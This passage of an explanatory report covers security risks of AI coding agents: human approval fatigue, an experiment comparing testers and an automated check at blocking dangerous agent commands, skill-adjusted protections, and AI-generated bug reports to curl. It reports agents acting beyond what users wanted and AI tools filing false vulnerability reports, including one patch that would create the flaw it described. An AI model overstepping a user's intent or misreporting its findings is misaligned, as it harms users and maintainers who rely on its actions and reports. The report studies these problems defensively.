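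None of this measures security. The invoice page from the first section would count as a verified success because it passes its tests and the builder is happy with it. A session in which the agent left a password in a public file while building a working program would count too. An abandoned session may be safer for everyone else, since it leaves no new program online for an attacker to find.

Experts also have more actions to supervise per instruction. Each instruction leads to about 5 agent actions in a typical novice session and about 12 in an expert one. If the other terms in Hₐ were equal, each expert instruction would have 2.4 times the expected harm. For example, if a novice stops 10% of dangerous actions, 90% get through. An expert could let only 37.5% through to keep the expected harm per instruction the same, so she would have to stop 62.5%. Precise instructions may make dangerous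 actions rarer, which would lower the percentage she has to stop, and novices may need more instructions to finish the same job. The study did not measure how either of these affects the danger.

### A dangerous command among routine requests

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct test of how well people spot a dangerous action. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the automated check used in auto mode.

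The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%) and the check blocked it in 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people refused 6 that the check allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
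| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check alone caught 937 commands (89.0%), and adding the human reviewers would have raised that to 943 (89.6%). People refused 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, compared with about 16 if they had caught them at their usual rate. They were therefore a poor backup, because they did worse than usual on the commands that got past the check. Neither caught the remaining 110, about one command in ten.

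Fatigue explains only part of the poor result. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, though the people who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Even early in a session, before testers had much reason to be tired, they approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

The test setting probably made people look worse than they are, because the testers had no code or customers of their own at stake and could reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. Yan's participants also had nothing real to lose and blocked a much larger share of unwanted actions, but they saw plain descriptions and far fewer prompts. Anthropic sells Claude Code, benefits when people let it run for longer, and published the test to justify making auto mode the default. The independent developer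 Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

A catch rate also leaves out false alarms, so a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%. Anthropic's earlier tests of the check measured both kinds of error. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. The second sample is small, and Anthropic has improved the check since then. At the time, Anthropic conceded that switching to the check was arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

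Some evidence from everyday use points the same way as the experiment. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, people chose their own mode, so those who approved manually may have been doing riskier work.

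The experiment does not compare testers by skill, and the average refusal rate of 13.6% could hide a large difference. If a tenth of the testers had been security specialists who refused every dangerous command, they would have accounted for about 105 of the 143 refusals, and everyone else would have refused only 4% of the dangerous commands they saw. It is equally possible that specialists approved dangerous commands as often as the others. The result is good evidence that approval by a typical tester is weak protection, but it does not show how much expertise improves that protection.

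Anthropic still advises users to personally review an agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems. Users can follow that advice only if they recognise such a change. A yoga teacher who asks an agent to clear out old bookings may think of it as tidying up and not realise that it changes a production system.

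## The same protection for everyone, or protection adjusted to skill

People approve most of what a coding agent asks to do, including dangerous commands, so toolmakers have good reason to build protections that depend less on the user's attention. They then have to decide whether to give the yoga teacher and a security engineer the same protections. This question is about accidents, where the user wants a safe site and isn't trying to get around the safeguards.

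### Four ways to protect a booking site

A secure default is a protection that is in place unless someone deliberately removes it. For example, an app builder could let only the site's owner and the student who made a booking read it, without the teacher having to do anything. An engineer who wanted a public scoreboard would have to write a rule that opens the scores to everyone. Replit's automatic separation of development and live databases is another secure default.

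The builder could instead adjust warnings or delays to the user's estimated skill. If the teacher's requests read like a beginner's, it might stop her when she clicks "publish", show her one student opening another's booking, and ask whether she wants to allow that. Someone whose requests mention session tokens would see a one-line note or nothing.

Limits can also depend on what is at stake. Anyone could publish a class timetable immediately. Once the site started to take payments or store notes about injuries, the builder would keep it private until it passed stricter checks. The builder would also require a specialist company to handle any card payments.

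Finally, the builder could require a review before release. An automated reviewer or a paid expert would log in as one student, try to open another student's booking, and block publication if that worked.

A toolmaker can combine these designs, for instance by requiring an expert's review only for sites that hold health data. Only the adjusted warnings require the toolmaker to guess how skilled the user is.

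### Do novices need more protection, and experts less?

One argument for adjusting protections to skill is that they take time, and beginners benefit more from them because they miss more flaws. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, on the blog Schneier on Security, attributes the vulnerabilities in vibe-coded software partly to AI and partly to users who don't understand security. Experts who keep seeing warnings about things they already know may also learn to click past all of them, including important ones.

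Novices probably benefit more from each check. In the invented example from the first section, each of the novice's programs reached the public with 9 flaws and each of the expert's with 3. A review that removed 77% of them would remove 6.9 flaws per novice program and 2.3 per expert program, so the same review would give the novice three times as much protection per program. But the expert ships 20 programs and the novice 2, so exempting the expert from review would leave 46 extra flaws online, while exempting the novice would leave 14. The real difference between these totals might be smaller, because a reviewer would tend to find easy flaws, which the expert would already have caught.

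It is much less clear that experienced programmers can do without standard protections. In Jost and colleagues' experiment, five more years of programming experience improved the results only modestly, and none of Mousavi and colleagues' 44 professionals wrote fully secure code. A builder that relaxed its password rules for anyone who writes like a programmer would relax them for programmers like these. Security specialists may need less help, but the experiments included too few of them to show how much less.

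Needless warnings are harmful because they contribute to approval fatigue. But novices get tired too, so this is a reason to show everyone fewer and better warnings. Extra warnings may even serve novices badly, because an expert can often dismiss a false alarm in seconds, while a novice has no way to tell that it is false.

Novices do need a different kind of explanation. The teacher wouldn't understand "insecure direct object reference", but she would understand "Anna can read Ben's booking".

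### How a tool would judge skill

The simplest way to find out a user's skill level is to ask, but if choosing "professional developer" removes a delay, a hurried beginner has a reason to choose it. Honest answers can also mislead. In a small survey by Kudriavtseva and colleagues, students were more likely than veterans to rate themselves advanced at writing secure code with AI. A tool that relied on such answers could give veterans more protection than students.

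A tool could also infer skill from the conversation, as Anthropic did when it had a model rate users' expertise from their transcripts. But that rating mostly reflects command of the task, and a skilled user may not know how to protect data. An accountant who specifies every reconciliation rule would score as an expert, and the tool might drop its warnings just as her script leaves the salary file in a shared folder. A programmer with fifteen years in game graphics would also score as an expert while setting up his first customer database.

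### A classifier that is right 80% of the time

Suppose an app builder has 600 novice users and 400 expert users, and a classifier that labels 80% of each group correctly. The builder protects only the users labelled as novices. These numbers are invented.

| | Labelled novice, so protected | Labelled expert, so not protected |
|---|---|---|
| 600 novices | 480 keep their protection | 120 lose it |
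| 400 experts | 80 slowed needlessly | 320 spared |

Compared with protecting everyone, using the classifier spares 320 experts the protections but also leaves 120 novices without them. Those novices make up more than a quarter of the 440 people it labels as experts.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how much each mistake costs. Let *B* be the net benefit of protecting one novice, which is the expected harm avoided, including harm to her customers, minus the value of her lost time. Let *C* be the net cost of protecting one expert, which is the value of her lost time minus any harm avoided. Adjusting to skill beats protecting everyone when:

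320*C* > 120*B*, or *C* > 0.375*B*

It beats protecting nobody when:

480*B* > 80*C*, or *C* < 6*B*

Suppose a warning costs each expert $5 of working time and prevents no harm to them. If the warning is worth $10 to each novice, adjusting it to skill saves the experts $1,600 and costs the novices $1,200, so it is slightly better than warning everyone. If the warning is worth $50 to each novice, the novices lose $6,000, and warning everyone is much better.

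A more accurate classifier makes adjustment worthwhile more often. At 95% accuracy, *C* has to exceed only about 0.08*B*. False claims of expertise raise that threshold. If the builder asked users about their skill, and half the novices and all the experts claimed to be professionals, 300 novices would lose protection and 400 experts would be spared it, so the threshold would be 0.75*B*. The builder could also remove protection only when the classifier's confidence score was very high. If that left 30 novices unprotected and spared 200 experts, the threshold would fall to 0.15*B*.

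All of this holds only if protecting an expert does more harm than good. If the protection prevents enough harm in experts' programs, *C* is zero or negative, and even a perfect classifier cannot improve on protecting everyone. This is quite likely for standard protections that take little effort, such as safe password storage, because experience is only weakly linked to secure code.

Adjusting to the user's skill works better for explanations than for protections, because an explanation pitched at the wrong level does little damage. A novice who gets the short version of a warning can ask for the long one, and an expert who gets the long one can skip it. A builder could therefore vary the wording of warnings by skill while keeping every student's booking private by default.

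Secure defaults also provide a rough test of skill without a classifier. To share a private record, the user has to specify who can read it, and someone who does this correctly probably understands the choice. The test fails if the agent can remove the protection by itself or persuade the user to remove it, as the AI in the Thoughtworks case might have done with public file storage. The builder should require the user to make the change personally, after seeing a plain description of who would gain access.

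### Trials of tools that slow people down

Researchers have tested few of these designs on people, and there seems to be far more advice about protecting vibe coders than evidence that it works. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 266 academic and practitioner sources published up to September 2026. Of the 146 that deal directly with vibe coding, 58 are empirical studies or tool evaluations, and most of the others are experience reports, position pieces and secondary sources. The review lists safeguards first among the subjects that future work should evaluate.

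One of the better trials, reported in *HILDE* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025), tested an assistant whose warnings depend on the code instead of the user. A language model writes code piece by piece, choosing each piece from a list of candidates, and an ordinary assistant shows only the chosen pieces. The *HILDE* assistant also highlights the places where another candidate would significantly change the program. At the line that scrambles a password before storage, for example, the user can open a short menu of other methods, each with a note on how it differs, and pick a stronger one.

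Eighteen people, 16 of them students, completed two small tasks with HILDE and two with an ordinary assistant running on the same model. The researchers asked for code the participants would be comfortable putting in a public repository, without telling them to focus on security. Their code averaged 2.67 vulnerabilities with HILDE and 3.89 without it, a reduction of 31% (p = 0.01). Everyone who did the password task with the ordinary assistant stored passwords insecurely. Participants made 42 deliberate security repairs, 30 of them with HILDE.

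All participants described themselves as advanced or expert in Python but rated their knowledge of software security at 2.1 out of 5. A classifier based on programming skill might have hidden these warnings from the people who benefited from them. Anaya González and colleagues did not report results by skill, so the trial can't show whether beginners would have benefited more.

The extra attention took time. People waited an average of 76 seconds before accepting a suggestion from HILDE, compared with 36 seconds with the ordinary assistant. Whole tasks took about 30% longer, though this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). Participants reported similar mental effort with both tools. Too many highlights had overwhelmed people in early pilots, so the researchers filtered the highlights down to a handful of important decisions. Both experts and novices would benefit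 from such filtering.

A menu can also falsely reassure users, because it may not include the safest option. One task required a program to open files only inside a particular folder. HILDE users often chose a better check from the menu, but none blocked symbolic links, which are entries in a folder that point somewhere else. One person using the ordinary assistant fixed this after reading outside documentation. The 31% is not a good estimate for everyday work, because the researchers chose tasks likely to produce flaws. The underlying model is also now old.

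Olatunji, Klein and Djire (2026) tried a more unusual form of delay in *Do Not Copy/Paste*. They told a model to put invisible characters into the names in its code. The code looks normal but fails when someone pastes and runs it, so the person has to edit or retype it. They call this a soft barrier because it discourages careless copying without blocking access to the code.

In the pilot, 18 people solved two short Python exercises with GPT-5.2, and one of the two groups faced the barrier. That group rated how much they changed the code at 4.00 and 3.67 out of 5 on the two exercises, while the other group gave 1.00 both times. The group with the barrier also reported understanding the code better, and needed roughly two and a half to three times as many attempts to finish. Frustration stayed low in both groups.

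Nobody tested the finished code for vulnerabilities. Someone who edits a program just to make it run might understand it better, but might also delete a protection that seems to be in the way. Users can easily avoid the barrier by asking for clean code or running the text through a program that removes hidden characters. It was also unreliable, since with GPT-5.2 the invisible characters broke 85% of the correct solutions on one set of exercises and fewer than 1% on another. Olatunji and colleagues present the method as an experiment, not a finished product. They warn that using it without telling people would be deceptive, and that the characters can interfere with screen readers.

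A barrier to copying would not protect the yoga teacher, because her agent writes code straight into the project. Any delay for her would have to come before publication. Olatunji and colleagues also describe tools that ask for a summary, a test or a confirmation before code moves into a program, and these would suit an agent better. Confirmation alone is probably the weakest of the three, because people readily approve an agent's actions.

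### Limits set by what is at stake

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding (ITSM.60.043)* (2026) advises organisations to require more review, testing and approval as the risk of the code rises. Its example of lower-risk code is a prototype or internal tool that uses no sensitive data. Login software that handles secrets or personal information carries more risk, as does anything that supports critical infrastructure.

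Basing protection on the stakes has a practical advantage over basing it on skill, because an app-building service can often observe the stakes directly. Since it hosts the site, it can detect whether the site has a public address, connects to a payment company or lets strangers create accounts. These facts stay the same even if a user exaggerates her experience. A strict rule for payments would also cover a confident engineer who has never handled card numbers.

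Some stakes are harder to see. The teacher might add a box labelled "notes", which the builder would have no reason to treat as health data until students began describing their injuries in it. Even a chess club's site may store passwords that are valuable to an attacker if members use the same ones for email. Programs also change after release, so a check on the first day would miss a payment page added in the third month. A builder could reduce these problems by asking in plain language what each new field will contain and checking again whenever a change exposes more data or more people.

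Olatunji and colleagues suggest different defaults for beginner exercises, production patches, security-sensitive code and routine code. Apart from beginner exercises, these categories depend more on the task than on the user's skill. They would also handle a common case that a skill label gets wrong, when the same engineer builds a throwaway chart in the morning and repairs a login page in the afternoon.

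### Automated review and expert review

Compulsory review helps only if the reviewer finds real flaws and does not block too much harmless code. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* summarises a study of code that GPT models wrote in real conversations with developers. The researchers ran scanners over 2,315 snippets in C, C++ and C#, checked the warnings by hand and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 files. They then asked AI models to find and repair the flaws.

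In October 2024, GPT-4o detected and repaired about half of the 56 vulnerabilities. In September 2025, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each detected 44 to 46 of them and repaired 42 to 44, or between 75% and 80%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current ones would probably do better.

Even a good repair rate can leave many sites unsafe, because one flaw may be enough for an attacker. Deng and colleagues found an average of about six vulnerabilities in vibe-coded applications. If a review had a 77% chance of repairing each of six vulnerabilities in a web application, about 1.4 would remain on average, and only about one application in five would have none (0.77⁶ ≈ 0.21). This is only a rough guide, because it assumes the flaws are equally hard to repair and independent of each other, and it applies a rate from C-family snippets to web applications.

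The true rate could be lower for the booking site. A scanner had already flagged all 56 vulnerabilities in the study, which excludes flaws that depend on who is supposed to see what. To catch those, an automated reviewer would need the teacher to say that only she should see injury notes. It could ask her one question in ordinary language, create two test students, and try to read one student's notes from the other's account. People without a software background did reasonably well in Yan's study when the choices were written this plainly.

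False alarms are a bigger problem when a review can block publication. One file in the study held a single line that wrote a message to an error log. It had no real security problem, but the models reported several possible types of vulnerability. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* compares AI to a very sensitive smoke alarm for this reason. Its abstract warns that confident wrong answers pose risks for less experienced developers. If a false alarm blocked the teacher's site, she would need an expert to appeal to. Otherwise, she might tell her agent to keep changing the code until the warning disappeared, which could break something that worked.

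Experts are scarce, and their work is slow. Checking the scanners' warnings by hand was the study's main bottleneck and limited how many files the researchers could analyse. Suppose 1,000 users each publish two programs a year and an expert needs two hours to review each program. Reviewing everything would take 4,000 hours a year, more than two full-time experts could do. If a tenth of the programs handled payments or health data, reviewing only those would take 400 hours. Automated review for every program, with expert review where the stakes are high or the user disputes a result, therefore looks much more practical than expert review for all.

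In its guidance, Defra, the UK's environment department, calls for a person to approve any step in which AI output would change a database, run a command or enter the shared code. This protects data only if the person recognises a bad action, which the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's study rarely did. Adding an automated check would make the rule much stronger.

Someone also has to fix the problems a review finds. Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned organisations using AI to find flaws that they still need patching, asset management (knowing what software they run) and human expertise. Unlike a bank, the teacher has no staff for this, so an app builder that finds a flaw in her published site should offer her a tested repair with the warning, and take the exposed page offline if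 the danger is serious.

### The UK National Cyber Security Centre's position

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out its view of vibe coding on 24 March 2026. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, told the RSA Conference in San Francisco that toolmakers must design and train AI coding tools from the start not to introduce or spread vulnerabilities. In a blog post the same day, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that AI-generated code currently poses intolerable risks for many organisations, but he also saw signs that it could let experienced developers "massively increase their productivity".

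Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* lists six safeguards from the post:

- AI tools should write secure code by default.
- Organisations should demand proof of where a model came from, to guard against hidden backdoors.
- AI should review all code, including code written by people.
- Fixed rules should limit what a program can do, even after an attacker has compromised it.
- Hosting platforms should contain the damage from bad code.
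- AI should handle routine security work such as documentation, tests and threat modelling (working out how someone might attack the program).

None of these depends on the user's skill. The fixed rules are especially useful for novices because they still work when everyone has missed the flaw. Chismon mentions lists of the web addresses an application may contact. On the booking site, such a list could stop a hijacked program from sending student records to an attacker's server. It would not stop someone reading a stranger's booking through the site itself, so it works best alongside access rules.

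Horne's speech also helps explain why the agency wants to change the tools. ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses* reports the NCSC's finding that defects per line of code have stayed broadly constant, while the amount of source code in systems doubles every 42 months on average. The total number of defects therefore doubles at the same pace, and the rate per line would have to fall by about 18% a year to hold that total steady. More careful experts could achieve only part of that reduction, since much of the new code may come from people who never read it.

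The NCSC's list is expert judgement, and the agency does not present it as a tested solution. The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks* quotes the agency as conceding in its post that "no one yet knows exactly what we need to introduce". App builders are well placed to find out. A builder could give all its users secure defaults, randomly assign half to warnings adjusted to their estimated skill and half to identical warnings, and have security testers count the exploitable flaws in the sites each group publishes.

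## AI-found bug reports from skilled and unskilled reporters

AI security tools now produce suspected flaws much faster than people can check whether they are real, and anyone can send the results to a program's maintainers, the people who look after its code. A skilled reporter does most of the checking before sending anything, but an unskilled reporter may not know that the results need checking and so may leave all of it to the maintainers.

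### From a suspicious line to a vulnerability

AI security tools often start from a mismatch between what code does and what it should do. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and still leads curl, has published several examples from the program, which transfers data and has an estimated thirty billion installations. In one case, a tool flagged a function whose comment contradicted its code. Another finding was that during transfers over TFTP, a simple file transfer protocol, curl accepted data from any address instead of only from the server it had started with.

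At this stage the tool has found only a possible vulnerability. Suppose it flags the line `strcpy(buffer, name)`, which in C copies a name into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it fits. A name that is too long would overwrite whatever is stored next to that space. Whether this is a vulnerability depends on facts outside that line.

A person first has to check that a name that is too long can reach the line, because earlier code may already reject such names. In September 2025, the security researcher Joshua Rogers correctly reported a flaw in krb5-ftp, a little-used part of curl. Other faults had stopped that code from working at all, so no attacker could have reached the flaw. The maintainers removed the feature.

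The risk also depends on who supplies the name. A long name typed by the person running the program only crashes their own copy, but if the name comes from a server on the internet, anyone who runs a malicious server can control it. The TFTP flaw was serious in this respect because anyone able to send data to the user's computer could insert false content into the transfer.

Finally, the flaw has to lead to harm. In October 2026, curl fixed one of its worst flaws in years, which could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. According to Stenberg, a successful attack would need, among other things, an upload of about 135 kilobytes, a pattern of memory use that differs between systems, and attack code that fits into about 23 bytes. A crash is much more likely, so the team rated the flaw high instead of critical. Luna Tong of Anthropic found the flaw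 with the company's OSS Scanner and sent a complete setup for reproducing it, and the maintainers confirmed it within hours.

AI tools seem to be weakest at judging harm. *Narratives Mislead* finds that language models misjudge the severity of flaws reported to companies, and Stenberg says they often can't tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. He adds that human reporters have the same difficulty.

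### The work that a false report creates

Stenberg's public list of false AI-written reports to curl includes two about `strcpy`. A reporter can produce such a report in minutes, and automation bias may lead them to believe it. Stenberg thinks many of these reporters wanted to help. In July 2025, three or four members of the security team each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report, or roughly 1.5 to 12 hours per report.

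Suppose 100 reports arrive and each takes two hours to check. These numbers are invented, but two hours is near the low end of curl's range. If 5% of the reports are valid, the maintainers spend 200 hours to find 5 real flaws, or 40 hours per flaw. If 50% are valid, they spend 4 hours per flaw.

Now suppose a skilled reporter checks the 100 candidates in the 5% case before sending them, and correctly judges 90% of the real flaws and 90% of the false ones. On average, she sends 4.5 of the 5 real flaws and 9.5 of the 95 false ones. The maintainers then need 28 hours, or about 6 hours per real flaw. Most of her reports are still false because so few of the candidates were real.

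### What happened at curl

The curl project ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, from April 2019 until Stenberg ended it on 31 January 2026. He says it led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports were real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5% were.

As of July 2025, about 20% of that year's reports were obvious AI fabrications and about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many of the people who submitted the remaining three-quarters, in ways that were harder to spot.

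Skilled researchers were finding real flaws with AI in the same period. Google's Big Sleep team reported one in August 2025. Rogers then sent a list of more than 200 potential problems, found mostly with an AI code analyser called ZeroPath, and the maintainers merged about 50 fixes from it. He later sent two more lists, and Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle also sent two. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 13 December 2025 that two of that week's six reports were clearly AI fabrications, but that AI tools had found all three of the vulnerabilities then awaiting publication.

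After the bounty ended, curl briefly took reports through GitHub, then returned to its old platform, HackerOne, on 1 March 2026, still without rewards. It began to receive many good reports.

| Period | Reports to curl | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Less than half the 2025 rate | Above 15% |
| 2025 | About two a week in the first half | Below 5% |
| April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15% to 16% |
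| November 2026, one scan by Anthropic | 45 at once | 11% |

Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that by late May, curl was receiving more than one report per day. On 14 May alone, it received 18, which would have been two months' worth two years earlier. By October, he considered the fabricated reports practically gone, and every recent report had involved AI.

Better reports did not reduce the maintainers' workload, because a valid report creates more work than a false one. Someone has to write a patch, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish an explanation. If this takes 10 hours per real flaw, the 100 reports in the example above, with 5% valid, would need 200 hours of checking and 50 of repair. With twice as many reports and 15% valid, checking would take 400 hours and repair 300. The total would rise from 250 hours to 700, even though checking time per real flaw would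 fall from 40 hours to about 13.

The strain on curl's maintainers became so great that they refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg called this possibly their best project decision in a long while. By the end of the month, the maintainers had no evidence that attackers had benefited, though it was too early to rule this out.

### How much was the user and how much the tool

The user's skill probably explains much of the difference between reports in 2025, while better tools probably explain most of the improvement in 2026. In a talk covered by the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg blamed people more than AI, since AI makes reports easy to submit and marketers tell people that this works. The results Rogers and Fort got at the height of the false reports support his view. But they used specialised code analysers, while many of the careless reporters may have used ordinary chatbots,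 so the comparison does not separate the effect of skill from that of the tool, although knowing which tool to use was part of their advantage.

The end of the bounty complicates the comparison with 2026. It may have driven away people who submitted guesses in the hope of a reward, and reports fell substantially in February. But it can't explain why the number of good reports then rose without payment. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same trend.

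A much larger study, *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), points the same way. It examined 120,918 bug reports, including ordinary bugs, from 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026, and found signs of AI involvement in 3,000. Among those that maintainers ruled on, the share judged valid rose by about 4.9 percentage points per quarter, after adjustment for the project and the role AI played.

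Over the same period, the number of accounts sending AI-involved reports grew from 259 in 2024 to 1,385 in the first nine months of 2026. An influx of inexperienced reporters should have lowered the quality of reports, so the rise in quality is evidence that the tools improved. This evidence isn't conclusive, because many of the new accounts may belong to experienced developers who had just started using AI. The share of AI-involved reports without a clear verdict also grew, from 43% to 52%, and those reports may be worse than the ones with a verdict.

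The validity of reports still varied with how people used AI. Reports had 2.25 times the odds of being valid when AI helped reproduce the bug, and 1.42 times the odds when it helped diagnose the cause. Using AI to write the report had no significant effect. However, maintainers rejected 23.5% of the AI-generated reproducers (short programs or instructions meant to trigger the bug) that they evaluated, compared with 5.1% of other reproducers. A reporter who asks AI for a reproducer still has to run it and check that it shows what the report claims.

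Liu and colleagues followed this advice. They verified the claims in 53 reports of AI-found bugs before sending them, and took responsibility for answering maintainers' questions. Maintainers accepted 37 of the reports, or 70%, compared with 25.5% in the researchers' dataset. The difference is encouraging, but the researchers' care may not explain all of it, because they also chose which bugs to report and where.

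Maintainers still have to do some of the checking, even when the tools are strong. In May 2026, curl received a scan by Mythos, an Anthropic model that was then available only to selected organisations. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and after several hours of work the curl team agreed with one. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner reported 45. The team confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that 3 were not bugs. The remaining report was also wrong, and its suggested patch would have created the flaw it described.

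The 45 reports came with reproducers, so most of the remaining disagreement was about harm. Stenberg says AI tools now often find strange combinations of curl's options that nobody is likely to use. A reproducer can show that such a combination misbehaves, but judging whether it endangers anyone requires knowledge of how people use curl. Even a security specialist may lack that knowledge. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl, apparently with OpenAI's models, and found 22 issues. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 12 June 2026, the curl team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

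### Junior and senior analysts

The curl reports don't record each reporter's experience, so they can't show whether senior analysts rely on AI more wisely than junior ones. Experiments on reverse engineering, working out what a program does without its source code, give more direct evidence. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) describes one by Basque and colleagues, who recorded how 48 novices and experts worked with a language model. They divided each person's score by the time taken, and this rate distinguished self-described experts from novices.

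That rate is a useful measure of skill but a poor measure of overreliance. Someone who scores 40 points in an hour has the same rate as someone who scores 80 in two hours, although the second person understood twice as much. An analyst who accepts the model's answers without checking them could therefore look as good as a careful one.

*REx86* (2025) compared a group using a language model adapted for reverse engineering with a group using the standard version and a group working without AI. The 63 people who agreed to take part were undergraduate cybersecurity students, so the experiment had no senior group for comparison.

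A better test would give junior and senior analysts the same mix of real and false AI findings. Researchers would count separately how many real flaws each analyst confirmed and how many false findings each accepted.

### Proof, deposits and reputation

At curl, mild measures against false reports failed. Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Reporters he banned could open new accounts the next day. Other programmes have made it harder or more expensive to submit a report. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, collect many of their rules, including these:

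| Rule | Example | Likely cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the flaw works | GitHub tightened this rule in May 2026 | Time and technical skill |
| Limit on reports | Immunefi allows new researchers one a day until their first paid report | Someone else may report the next flaw first |
| Deposit | Cantina keeps the money for spam and returns it for honest mistakes | Money up front, and the risk that a reviewer mistakes an error for spam |
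| Reputation threshold | Node.js on HackerOne blocks new researchers without a record | No way to start there |

Requiring proof seems the fairest of these, because it tests the report instead of the reporter's history. AI has also made the requirement easier to meet. Stenberg says that a good reproducer, once difficult for reporters to produce, now takes "a prompt or two". But some flaws are dangerous to prove. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked secrets, reported exposed private keys, and reviewers closed the reports because it had not shown that the keys could be exploited. Doing so would have required an attack.

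A deposit works well only if reviewers can tell a mistake from spam. Suppose the deposit is $50, and reviewers label 10% of an honest newcomer's reports as spam but 90% of a careless reporter's. The newcomer loses an average of $5 per report and the careless reporter loses $45. If reviewers wrongly label half of the newcomer's reports, her average loss rises to $25 and she may well give up. Stenberg rejected an entry fee for curl partly because it would put off some people with real findings, and partly because international payments would create more work.

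Driving away honest researchers can also make software less safe. Oyama and colleagues model a race in which researchers and attackers look for the same severe flaws. Stricter reporting rules raise costs only for researchers, since attackers never submit reports. In the main example, these rules shrink the pool of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If checking reports costs the company nothing, its total costs rise by about 9%, because attackers reach more flaws first. If checking is expensive enough, the savings outweigh this loss. Stricter rules are most likely to hurt companies that would lose a lot from a break-in.

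The model probably understates the benefit of such rules because it has no separate group of careless reporters to deter. In the model, the number of reports depends on how hard the experts search. A rule that removed mostly false reports would save the company much more checking for each real flaw that went unreported.

The curl project kept receiving useful reports after it stopped paying for them. By November 2026, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years. AI has made vulnerabilities easier to find, which probably explains much of this, and a less famous project might not attract as much unpaid help.

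Since 26 October 2026, curl has also asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess them. Newcomers can read why the maintainers accepted some reports and rejected others, which is feedback they would not get under a reputation threshold. However, attackers can read about the flaws before curl releases a fix.

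## Unskilled attackers and access by verified identity

Most of the people who sent false reports to curl probably meant no harm. An attacker can use the same AI tools to steal from a program's users, and the tools may make this possible for people who previously lacked the skill. Protections against accidents could rely on the user wanting a safe result, but an attacker has good reason to lie about her experience and plans. OpenAI and Anthropic now ask people to verify their identity before their models will help with the riskiest security work.

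### What an uplift trial measures

Uplift is how much better people do with an AI tool than similar people do without it. To measure it for cyberattacks, researchers give AI to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers and ask everyone to break into the same practice computers, which have deliberate weaknesses. If 10% of novices succeed without AI and 28% with it, the uplift for novices is 18 percentage points.

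The measured gain from AI depends heavily on how hard the exercises are. An expert who already succeeds 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points. If nobody can finish an exercise even with the AI, the gain is zero for everyone. A larger gain for novices may therefore mean only that the exercise was easy for the experts.

Uplift is also different from danger. The harm that a group of attackers does in a year is roughly:

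**M × k × s × L**

Here M is the number of people who attack, k is the number of attacks each of them makes, s is the share of attacks that succeed, and L is the average loss from a successful attack. A trial mainly measures the change in s. In this invented example, novices gain 18 points and experts gain 5:

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People who attack (M) | 1,000 | 20 |
| Attacks per person per year (k) | 1 | 10 |
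| Success without AI (s) | 2% | 60% |
| Success with AI (s) | 20% | 65% |
| Loss per successful attack (L) | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Yearly harm without AI | $100,000 | $12 million |
| Yearly harm with AI | $1 million | $13 million |

With AI, each expert still does 650 times as much harm as each novice. AI also adds more to the experts' total harm ($1 million) than to the novices' ($900,000), even though it improves the experts' success less.

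M and k can also change outside a trial. If AI led another 5,000 novices to try, the novices' total would rise to $6 million. If it let each expert run twice as many attacks, the experts' total would reach $26 million. A trial in which everyone attempts the same few exercises would miss most of both effects.

### RAND's trial with chatbots from 2025

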